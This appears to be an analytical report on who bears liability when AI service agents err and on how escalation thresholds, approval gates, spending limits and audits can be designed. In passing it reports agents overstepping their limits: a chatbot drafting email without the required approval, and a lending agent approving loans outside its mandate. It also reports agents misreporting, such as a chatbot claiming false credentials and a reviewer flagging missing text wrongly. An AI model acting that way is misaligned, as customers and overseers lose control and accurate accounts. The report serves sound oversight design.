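Suppose a shopper asks for a refund on a faulty $60 jacket and the agent wrongly refuses. The shopper loses $60. The shop keeps the $60 but loses some future business, and ends up $5 worse off. (If the shopper would never have come back, the shop would gain from the mistake.) A review still costs $4, so the shop's own threshold under the cost rule is 1 − 4/5, or 0.20. An agent that estimates a 25% chance that refusing is correct may therefore refuse without escalating.

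With both losses counted, an error costs $65 and the threshold is about 0.94. Legal liability can bring the shop's threshold closer to that level. If one shopper in ten recovers the $60, the shop's expected loss from an error is $5 + 0.1 × $60, or $11, and its threshold rises to about 0.64.

| Shoppers who recover their loss | Shop's expected loss per error | Shop's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | 0.20 |
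| One in ten | $11 | 0.64 |
| Half | $35 | 0.89 |
| All | $65 | 0.94 |

The first few claims raise the threshold the most, but an agent probably makes most of its refusals at high confidence. If one shopper in ten recovers their loss, an agent that is 80% sure would still refuse without a review, because the shop expects to bear only $2.20 of the $13 expected loss. With so few claimants, raising the threshold to 0.94 would require paying each of them $600, ten times what they lost.

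Needless escalations also make shoppers wait. If the wait costs a shopper $3, the full cost of a review is $7, and the threshold is 0.89 once everyone's losses are counted. A law that charged the shop for every wrong refusal but never for a delay would lead it to escalate slightly too often.

### Companies answer for their own chatbots

In the best-known ruling, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake, though the mistake was smaller than most of this report's examples. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral when the chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference. In February 2024, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to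 compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024). The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one page of a company's website against another.

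The ruling has limits. It came from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline apparently didn't rely on any disclaimer in its terms. According to a later article cited by Sookman, the chatbot didn't use AI. The tribunal required only reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot and sent doubtful questions to staff might have won.

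Judging whether a company took reasonable care can involve the same cost rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. For the jacket, a $4 review would have spared the shopper an expected loss of $12, so the shop was careless by Hand's test. A shop that had never measured its agent's errors would struggle to dispute this.

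A German court has gone further in a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic surgery company. The chatbot told people that the company's two doctors held specialist titles they didn't have, and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, explains that the court treated the chatbot as part of the company's own organisation and held that correct programming and accurate training data would not excuse the company. On that approach, even a well-chosen escalation threshold wouldn't protect a company from liability.

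The court ordered the company to stop under unfair competition law but awarded no damages. The ruling wasn't final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Aesthetify's response to a warning letter suggests that it could have prevented the problem. It switched the chatbot off, adjusted it and switched it on again, and from then on the chatbot answered such questions neutrally, according to Härting's *A Chatbot Gone Astray*.

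The security specialist Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. Google both trains the model and publishes the summaries, so the court didn't have to divide the blame between a supplier and a customer.

A court in Hangzhou reached the opposite result when a user sued the developer of a chatbot that had promised to pay US$14,000. City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000* reports that the court found that an AI cannot make a binding promise and that the developer's user agreement and disclaimers were sufficient. The defendant's role may explain much of the difference. A developer of a general chatbot can plausibly tell users not to rely on it, but a shop that puts an agent on its returns page invites customers to rely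 on it.

### A promise that no employee saw

Suppose the shop's agent writes "we'll refund your $180", although the manager had told it to ask a colleague about anything above $100. American contract law gives the shop little help. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by a person. Under the act, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the party it binds. Sookman cites an earlier case, from 1972, in which an American court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

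Whether the $180 promise binds the shop still depends on ordinary contract law, including how much authority the agent appeared to have. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which comes from its instructions, from its apparent authority, which comes from what the business leads customers to believe. The manager's $100 limit restricts only the actual authority. A shopper who sees the shop's logo and a confident answer cannot know that the limit exists. Software that holds the promise back until a colleague approves it therefore protects the shop, but an instruction to escalate does not if the agent ignores it.

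The 1999 act gives companies a reason to add one kind of approval step. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as ordering 10 jackets instead of one, can undo the transaction if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A shop can avoid such disputes by asking customers to confirm their orders. The rule doesn't help a shop whose own software made the mistake.

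### When the supplier takes part in the decision

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff is asking the court to hold the software's supplier responsible. Nobody asked for that in Moffatt or the Hamm case, which decided whether a company or its chatbot was to blame. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

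American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent and that its software put protected groups at a disadvantage. As Lin read the complaint, the software was not "simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She contrasted Workday with the supplier of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty, which would not be an agent.

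That distinction matters for low-code builders, where the customer writes the criteria in plain language. If a personnel manager tells an agent to reject applicants without a driving licence, the software applies the employer's rule. If the manager writes "reject weak candidates", the model decides what counts as weak, and the platform provider's position is closer to Workday's. Vague instructions, which non-experts are likely to write, may therefore increase the provider's exposure to liability.

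An approval gate could reduce the supplier's liability. *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, a summary by the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, notes that the court stressed Mobley's allegations of fully automated decisions without meaningful human oversight. A supplier that ships a gate by default can argue that recruiters made the decisions. Chang points out that this argument is weak if recruiters almost never depart from a recommendation, because the recommendation then has the same effect as an automatic rejection and the supplier is still the employer's agent. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way about SCHUFA's credit scores.

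Chang would not extend this liability to everyone in the chain. A company that only publishes a model for others to download has no contract to screen anyone's applicants, so the employer that runs the model is solely liable. By the same logic, a provider that only licenses its model to a platform would be harder to hold liable than the platform.

The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to sue together, even though employers may have used the features differently, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Lin ruled on June 22, 2026 that under California law Workday would answer directly for its own conduct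 as an agent, whether or not its customers were liable. Workday then failed to get permission for an early appeal.

On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that it is only a software vendor, customers switch on and configure the features, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, many of the 15,000 may have no claim against Workday. But that wouldn't show who was responsible at the 112, where the employer turned the feature on and Workday's model produced the scores. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided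 whether Workday discriminated or was in fact an agent.

A ruling in August 2026 attributed an agent's conduct to its user. Perplexity's AI browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and shopped at their request. Amazon won an order in March to stop it, but a federal appeals court overturned the order, holding that the user "accesses" the website and the AI tool does not, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The case concerned a computer intrusion statute, and Retail Insight Network notes that the court confined its ruling to the facts before it. The ruling is reasonably consistent with the Mobley case if whoever makes a choice is responsible for it. Perplexity's users had told the agent to shop, whereas Mobley alleges that employers let Workday's software choose among applicants.

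None of these courts has ruled on an agent that moved money when it should have stopped and asked.

### Is an unsafe default a defective product?

A shopper or applicant who can't show carelessness might argue that the software was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. The directive expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, so a low-code builder is a product and its provider is a manufacturer.

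The 1985 rules suited goods that were finished when they left the factory. A manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a needed safety update, while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control. If a platform provider replaces the model behind an agent and the agent no longer pauses for approval before dangerous actions, the provider can't defend itself by pointing to how the product behaved before the replacement.

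A customer becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use. Choosing "Never ask" from a menu probably isn't a substantial modification, because the provider built that option and should have foreseen its use. Connecting a customer-service agent to the heating controls in a block of flats might be one, if the provider's risk assessment didn't cover that use.

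Suppose a commercial email agent permanently deletes someone's family photos because its confirmation step was off by default. The directive covers the destruction of private data, and it treats a product as defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. A default is part of the design, and a provider can easily foresee that many customers will never change it.

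The provider would answer that the product had the switch and the manual recommended using it. It could add that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. This defence is much stronger if the customer turned off a strict default after a clear warning, but weak if the action can't be undone, the confirmation step would have been almost no burden, and the person who lost the photos never saw the manual. A court could well find a defect in that case, although no court has yet done so. For a high-risk system, a breach of the AI Act's oversight requirements might also help the claimant, because the directive requires courts to presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question.

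Advice is harder to classify. Suppose a climber asks the outdoor shop's agent whether a frayed harness is still safe. The agent says yes instead of passing the question to staff, and the climber is injured in a fall. The directive covers the injury, but its introduction excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The provider would argue that the answer was only information, and the climber would reply that the software was defective because it answered instead of escalating.

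Most of the losses in this report fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, so the shop can't recover its $40,000 of mistaken refunds. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, such as the shopper's $60, and discrimination by itself, so the rejected applicant can't claim either. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other kinds of claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Shoppers and applicants therefore have to rely on contract, consumer and discrimination law, which differ more from country to country.

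American claimants are also testing product liability. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes claims that an agent lacked adequate safeguards or that its developer failed to warn users of its limits. Florida's attorney general has made such a claim against OpenAI. The firm warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look careless once industry standards settle. If most builders came to hold payments for approval by default, a provider that didn't would find its choice harder to defend.

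### American laws and bills

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the model provider, the platform provider and the shop. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) points out.

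The statute therefore stops the shop from blaming the agent, but the shop can still blame the platform's default. The platform can in turn blame the manager for choosing "Never ask". How a court divides the loss may depend on records of who changed which setting, and when. Connecticut has a narrower rule. Its SB 5, effective October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

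Neither law specifies how much each company should pay. Some bills in the US Congress would come closer. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue an AI system's developer under product liability rules. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place mainly if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also forbid contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability.

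Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developer publishes enough technical information about the model. The rationale is that experts can judge the output and should be responsible for relying on it. That reasoning is weak when the user is a support manager who cannot interpret a model's technical documentation.

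The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026 with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Liability would depend largely on how "unintended" is interpreted. If an agent rejects an applicant because a manager wrote a bad rule, the developer could argue that the agent did what the customer intended. None of these bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its new session begins in January 2027 will have to start again.

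### Who could have prevented the mistake most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a general answer in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which is to place the loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. Affected persons usually can't prevent the error, or bargain over it beforehand.
2. A company that has to pay for errors will prevent those that cost more than prevention does.
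3. One company in the chain can prevent a given kind of error more cheaply than the others.
4. Courts or legislators can identify that company.
5. So the law should make that company pay.

The claim about affected persons is the easiest to accept. A shopper can't inspect the agent's settings and doesn't negotiate an escalation threshold before buying something. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons reads the Moffatt ruling in these terms, because the tribunal evidently thought the airline was better placed than its customer to make the chatbot accurate. If shoppers and shops could bargain freely, it would matter much less who was liable, since a shopper who valued a review at more than $4 could pay for it.

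Liability changes how companies behave only if people bring claims. As the jacket example shows, a company that pays one victim in ten will still skip most of the reviews it should do. People with small losses need a cheaper route than an individual lawsuit, such as a tribunal like the one Moffatt used, a regulator, or a joint action like the one against Workday.

For some errors, it is obvious who could have prevented them at the lowest cost. Suppose a platform provider with 5,000 shops as customers can build a separate approval switch for payments for $50,000, or $10 a shop. If each shop had to discover the problem and work around it, at $300 of staff time, the total would be $1.5 million. The provider should therefore pay for losses caused by the missing switch. The shop should pay if it forgot to tell the agent that faulty goods are exempt from the 30-day limit, because nobody else could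 have known.

Many errors have several causes. A refund may go wrong because of a permissive default, a vague instruction and an overconfident model, when fixing any one of them would have prevented the error. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) calls this the problem of many hands, where an outcome has so many contributors that it is hard to say who is responsible. It also cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", where a human operator is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A colleague who approved the refund as the sixtieth request of the morning could easily be blamed in this way.

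Singhal would hold people and institutions accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. That is a fair guide, but escalation splits these between two parties, since the provider has much of the knowledge and the shop has the authority to set the limit. If either bore the whole loss, the other would have no reason to share what it knows.

Courts can divide a loss by fault, which gives everyone some reason to be careful but makes each case expensive to decide. A simpler rule would make the provider liable for errors under its default settings and the customer liable for errors under settings it had loosened. This rule is attractive because software can record who changed a setting, but it also tempts the provider to ship a default so strict that nearly every customer loosens it and takes on the liability with one click. The behavior of Claude Code's users suggests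 that people loosen settings quickly. The rule would work only if an ordinary business could operate under the default.

Another objection is that the cheapest avoider may be unable to pay. Suppose an agent's answer to a question about a damaged harness has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being wrong and causing an injury that costs $400,000. The expected loss is $8, twice the cost of a review. But if the shop has only $50,000, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1. Since that is less than the cost of a review, the shop will let the agent answer, and an injured climber will recover at best an eighth of the damage. This is a reason to hold the platform provider liable too, or to require the shop to carry insurance.

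Contracts can also leave the shop with losses that the law would otherwise assign to the platform provider. If a court makes the provider pay a shopper, an indemnity may require the shop to reimburse the provider. A liability cap may also stop the shop from recovering its own losses. Chang regards such clauses as the normal way to share risk after arm's-length bargaining. That may describe Workday's large corporate customers, but a shop that accepts standard terms online doesn't bargain. A lower subscription price could in principle compensate the shop for the risk, but it would need to know the agent's error rate to tell whether the discount was large enough.

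PYMNTS, citing Frankfurt Kurnit's analysis, reports that these clauses don't bind consumers or regulators. The EU directive also forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. An injured climber can therefore still seek compensation from the provider, but if the shop reimburses the provider afterwards, the provider may have little reason to improve its default.

### What insurers exclude and offer

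Insurance could pay the climber when the shop can't, but many insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though insurers may not use that permission if they get it.

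If a shop has an older policy, its insurer may add the exclusion at the next renewal. Even without the exclusion, a general liability policy mainly covers injury and property damage, so it might pay for the climber's fall but not for 200 wrongly refused refunds. The shop would need a policy for professional errors to cover those, and a single $60 claim would be far below the deductible.

Insurers can handle many separate accidents more easily than one mistake that occurs everywhere at once. Singhal points out that copies of a model share its defects, so a single flaw can reach every deployment. If a new model stops escalating questions about damaged equipment, thousands of shops may face claims in the same month, and insuring many shops would do little to reduce the insurer's risk.

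Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Financial Times reported the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy would help a shop whose platform had switched to a worse model more than one whose agent had been 85% accurate from the start and had a threshold that let it refuse refunds on its own.

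Somebody must also measure the agent's accuracy before such a policy begins. A platform provider could do this for all its customers and buy a single policy to cover them. The insurer could then charge more for agents that issue payments without approval, and the shop's manager would see the extra charge next to the "Never ask" setting.

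## Which defaults and guardrails would make the thresholds sound?

An insurance charge next to "Never ask" might make the shop's manager hesitate, but the builder would still have to offer a better setting. The platform provider or the customer could choose that setting, or a second model could judge each action as it comes up.

### Provider, customer or automated reviewer

A platform provider could set minimum escalation requirements that no customer can loosen. With results from thousands of shops, it could notice a pattern, such as overpaying on old orders, long before any one shop did. Fixed requirements also protect shoppers and job applicants, who have no say in a company's settings, and a manager who tires of approval requests can't switch them off.

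The objection is that one rule rarely suits every customer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a product-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule blocks people who want to book through a specialist travel service, and it doesn't help people who never want to share their passport. Requiring a colleague to approve refunds above $100 would have the same problem, because the rule would cover nearly every refund at a furniture shop and none at a sock shop.

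The provider can avoid much of this by requiring a limit and leaving the amount to the customer. The builder would not publish an agent that can pay refunds until somebody had entered a maximum. A careless manager could still enter a million dollars, so the provider would probably need an upper bound of its own.

Others would leave the whole decision to the customer. The shop knows its margins, its staff rota and whether its regulars expect some goodwill on day 41. Its contract also makes it pay for nearly every mistake, and it seems unfair to charge a company for a decision it wasn't allowed to make.

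But the shop doesn't know how often the agent errs, and it doesn't bear the whole loss when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. A form that asks the manager only about the business can fix the first problem. The second remains, because the shop can honestly enter only its own $5 loss from a wrongly refused refund on the jacket. Only liability, regulation or a fixed minimum can make the threshold account for the shopper's $60 loss.

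An automated reviewer needs less configuration than either. It doesn't tire, and it can account for details that a $100 rule doesn't cover, such as whether a customer describes a split sole or a worn one. In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

The main objection is that customers may not know when such a reviewer is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" for drafting emails, and it created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user couldn't turn off the automatic approval and still use the tool.

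The reviewer also needs checking. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent in daily use, describes a model that critiqued the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had two bugs, one of which made it report that text was missing when it wasn't.

One reply is to let the reviewer tighten the rules but never loosen them. It could hold a payment that the rules allow, but not release one that they hold. Michael and Roesner saw ChatGPT's safety checks work this way when it refused to send an email worded like an attack. A mistake by the reviewer then causes a needless review rather than a wrong payment. But this doesn't reduce approval requests, and reducing them was much of the reason for having an automated reviewer. A shop might accept that for payments and let the reviewer release small edits such as order notes.

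### What the research prototypes have and the products lack

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems for setting an agent's permissions, mostly from research papers, and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found three recurring aims in the research: permissions should take little effort to set, the rules should have a precise, formal meaning, and enforcement should be deterministic, so that the same action always gets the same answer. A fourth aim is continuing control, which lets users change or withdraw a permission later.

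None of the 21 systems fully meets the first three aims. Five combine low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combine low effort with formal rules. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents do better on that point, but they tend to offer a choice between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

*AC4A* (2026) is one of the two systems that come closest. A user describes a permission in ordinary words, such as access to July's calendar, and a model turns it into a rule that the user checks before it takes effect. However, the system relies on each tool's makers to supply the enforcement code, which may use AI. Permissions can also overlap, so removing one doesn't guarantee that the agent loses access.

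These systems mostly serve a person who sets permissions for their own assistant, while the shop's agent serves strangers. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer-service agent can't let any one user's wishes determine what it may do.

The shop's task is easier in one respect, because its most important limits are amounts and dates. Typing a maximum refund takes a few seconds, the number is precise, and payment software can enforce it. But no form will make "anything unusual" precise.

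### Nine measures

In this table, "tested" means someone ran agents with and without the measure and compared the results. "Partly tested" means the evidence covers only part of the measure, or comes from replayed records or a simplified simulation.

| Measure | Who has to build or run it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for costs instead of a confidence level | Platform provider | Partly tested |
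| Gates by reversibility and size of loss | Platform provider, with amounts from the customer | Partly tested |
| Spending limits | Platform or payment provider, with amounts from the customer | Tested, in simulated businesses |
| A trial in which the agent only proposes | Platform provider, with the customer's staff | Partly tested |
| Autonomy that widens with a measured record | Platform provider | Only argued for |
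| Random audits of cases that didn't escalate | Platform provider draws the sample, customer checks it | Partly tested |
| A staffing check | Platform provider | Only argued for |
| Re-testing after a model change | Platform provider and customer | Partly tested |
| A safe action when no reviewer answers | Platform provider | Partly tested |

### Costs, gates and limits

A builder that asks how much each kind of mistake costs can set a separate threshold for each, which a single confidence setting cannot do. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, gives an example where a missed problem costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm costs three times as much. The system should then escalate an all-clear when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but an alarm only when that chance exceeds 33.3%.

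Some managers can't put a price on a wrong refusal. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) describes a standard solution, which is to ask people to choose between concrete outcomes. The builder might ask whether the manager would have colleagues do ten extra reviews to prevent one wrong refusal. If the manager would accept ten reviews but not twenty, and each review costs $4, preventing a wrong refusal is worth between $40 and $80 to the manager, and the threshold lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

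The evidence for this measure comes from *Act or Escalate?*, in which models chose better when the prompt stated the cost ratio and they reasoned for longer. It is still unclear whether support managers give sensible answers to such a form.

Gating actions by reversibility would have prevented the shop's original problem, where one switch covered both order notes and refunds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from reading data to actions that nobody can take back. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An internal order note meets all three conditions. A refund fails because the shopper has received the money and the shop can't take it back on its own.

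Other proposals also distinguish actions by whether they can be undone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists moving funds as irreversible and drafting something for a person as fully reversible. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) would let the same level of doubt lead to monitoring for a reversible action and to escalation for an irreversible one.

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained hidden malicious instructions. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks.

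| Gate | Harmful actions that would have needed approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Asks before every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with a check for data leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The classes improved protection but didn't reduce the number of requests. All 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks, so they are weak evidence about refunds. The labels are also hard to get right. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's labels with AI assistance, only 75 matched. This is a reason for the platform provider to do the classification instead of each support manager.

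Taking the size of the loss into account as well may help more. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) simulated five customer-service requests, including a routine return, a suspicious refund and a small goodwill coupon. The losses included the cost of wrongly refusing a customer. With no gate, the average loss was $302, and a cap on each action reduced it only to $287. Chen's gate counts each risky action against a limited risk budget and replaces actions that would exceed it with safer ones. At the tighter budgets, this reduced the loss to between $13 and $52.

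Those figures are low partly because the agent did less. The simple cap let through about 75% of what the agent asked to do, weighted by risk. When Chen's gate let through 77%, it lost $147, about half the loss under the cap. The five requests were invented, so they can't show what a real shop would save. They do show why a cap on each payment is weak, since an agent that may not refund $500 can still hand out ten $50 coupons. Chen's solution is to apply the limit to the total a customer receives over a period.

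Spending limits have the best experimental support. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated supply chain and stopped them from ordering more than their budgets allowed. Total costs fell by 25% to 41% for three models, because the limit prevented panic buying. For the strongest model, costs fell by only 3%.

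Newer models still need limits. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) reported in November that nine of 12 models fell for a dishonest seller's trap at least once, usually a repeated charge or a quote above the list price.

A limit also blocks legitimate payments. In the *APEX* (2026) experiments, a spending policy saved 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests went through. If a shop sets its daily refund limit too low, honest customers will have to wait for refunds once the limit is reached.

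The shop's payment software should also check the limit against the price and delivery date in the order record, because the agent may misstate them. *Janus* (2026) tested a lending agent whose model approved six loans outside its mandate when its instructions left out the rule. An agent without an enforced gate paid all six, while the gate refused them. But the gate relied on the amount the model declared, and in a further test it paid seven loans whose declared amounts were too low.

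### Earning more autonomy

During a trial, the agent proposes decisions and people still make them. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks, compares the agent to a junior engineer, who doesn't get full access on the first day.

The best field evidence comes from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which randomly assigned 80% of its live fraud-risk requests to a system that prepares an analysis for a human reviewer. *SHERLOCK* (2025) reports that average review time fell from 15.24 minutes to 3.13, and that experts accepted 82% of the analyses, compared with 31% under the old system. Better preparation probably explains much of the change, but less careful reading could produce the same figures, and acceptance doesn't prove that a decision was right.

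*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a 22-day deployment of software that checked delivery records. The software suggested answers while human auditors still reviewed every case, so each case added to the software's track record without extra auditing. The deployed version used programmed rules and never called a language model. When the researchers let a model handle 13% to 20% of cases, accuracy fell on all three test sets. A trial is useful partly because it can show whether a change like this lowers accuracy before any customer is affected.

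The shop could run its trial in the same way, with colleagues handling refunds as usual. Hiding the agent's proposal until the colleague has decided would make the comparison fairer, but the colleague would lose the time saving that JD.com measured. *ZeroGate* (2026) recommends settling details such as the list of actions, the acceptable failure rate and who would reverse the change before a trial starts. Otherwise a manager who wants the agent to succeed can decide afterwards that a 6% failure rate was acceptable.

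*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a company that tested a new support agent with a 5% limit on critical errors, which occurred in 0.7% of 722 segments. Experts found at least one consultation error in 25.9% of conversations in the control group and 9.3% of those with the new agent. The experts kept reviewing conversations after launch.

Autonomy could then widen one task at a time. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent should gain autonomy in a skill only with both good results and a person's recorded consent, but should lose it automatically if quality drops. *Soei* (2026) describes a similar scheme for coding agents, in which an agent can lose autonomy if a model upgrade worsens its results. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for scientific computing, still requires approval for its riskier actions because there isn't yet enough evidence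 to justify dropping the requirement.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds an upper limit that the agent's record can't change. The agent is allowed only the effects that are both in B, the set the user has authorised, and in P, the set its record seems to justify (P ∩ B). The paper proves that the agent then can't exceed B, provided that every action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter and the monitor correctly bounds each action's effects. At the shop, a good record might raise the limit on automatic refunds from $50 to $100, but never above a $200 ceiling that the administrator had set.

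The shop should base the agent's record on decisions that a colleague has checked, rather than on customer satisfaction. In a test scenario from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a service agent's memory counts an interaction as successful if the customer's satisfaction score is at least 90. By that measure, refunds succeed 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy succeeds 2% of the time, so an agent would earn autonomy by giving refunds.

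### Audits, staffing and model changes

Approval records show only the cases that escalated, so somebody has to check a random sample of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of cases fail. If 2% fail, the same calculation gives 228 checks, which would take a shop almost 13 days at 18 checks a day.

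Audits can also adjust the threshold automatically. In the simplest method from Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, a person reviews every case below a confidence cut-off and a random share, γ, of those above it. The company chooses α, the share of the agent's errors that it will allow to escape review. Each error that a reviewer finds changes the cut-off by

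η × (1 − π − α) / π

where η sets the size of the steps and π is the chance that the case would get a review, which is 1 below the cut-off and γ above it. With η = 0.001, γ = 0.02 and α = 0.10, an error found by a random check raises the cut-off by 4.4 percentage points. An error that was already below the cut-off lowers it by 0.01 points. The cut-off therefore climbs quickly when confident decisions turn out to be wrong.

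The method works even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, so it is attractive to a shop that can't measure calibration. After n errors, the expected share that escapes review is within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target. But if the shop's agent makes 80 errors a day, guaranteeing that this share is within five percentage points of the target takes 21,000 errors, or nearly nine months. Larger steps would shorten this but make the cut-off fluctuate widely. Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on screening harmful requests and labelling data, and assumed that reviewers catch every error they see.

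The target may also require more reviewers than the shop has. In the earlier example, 200 difficult requests a day contain 64 errors and 800 easy ones contain 16. Catching 90% of the errors would take about 600 reviews a day, because the reviewers would have to check all the difficult requests and half of the easy ones. The shop's two reviewers can handle a total of 120 a day. If they reviewed only difficult requests, they would catch about 38 of the 80 errors.

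A staffing check before the agent goes live would show the manager whether reviewers have enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* states the condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of reviews, L is the time each one takes and C is the reviewers' available time. For 600 six-minute reviews a day, the shop needs 3,600 minutes and has 720. That is enough for 120 reviews, including the 18 audits, which leaves room for 102 escalated cases. The builder could run this check during set-up and block publication until the manager adds staff or gives the agent less to do.

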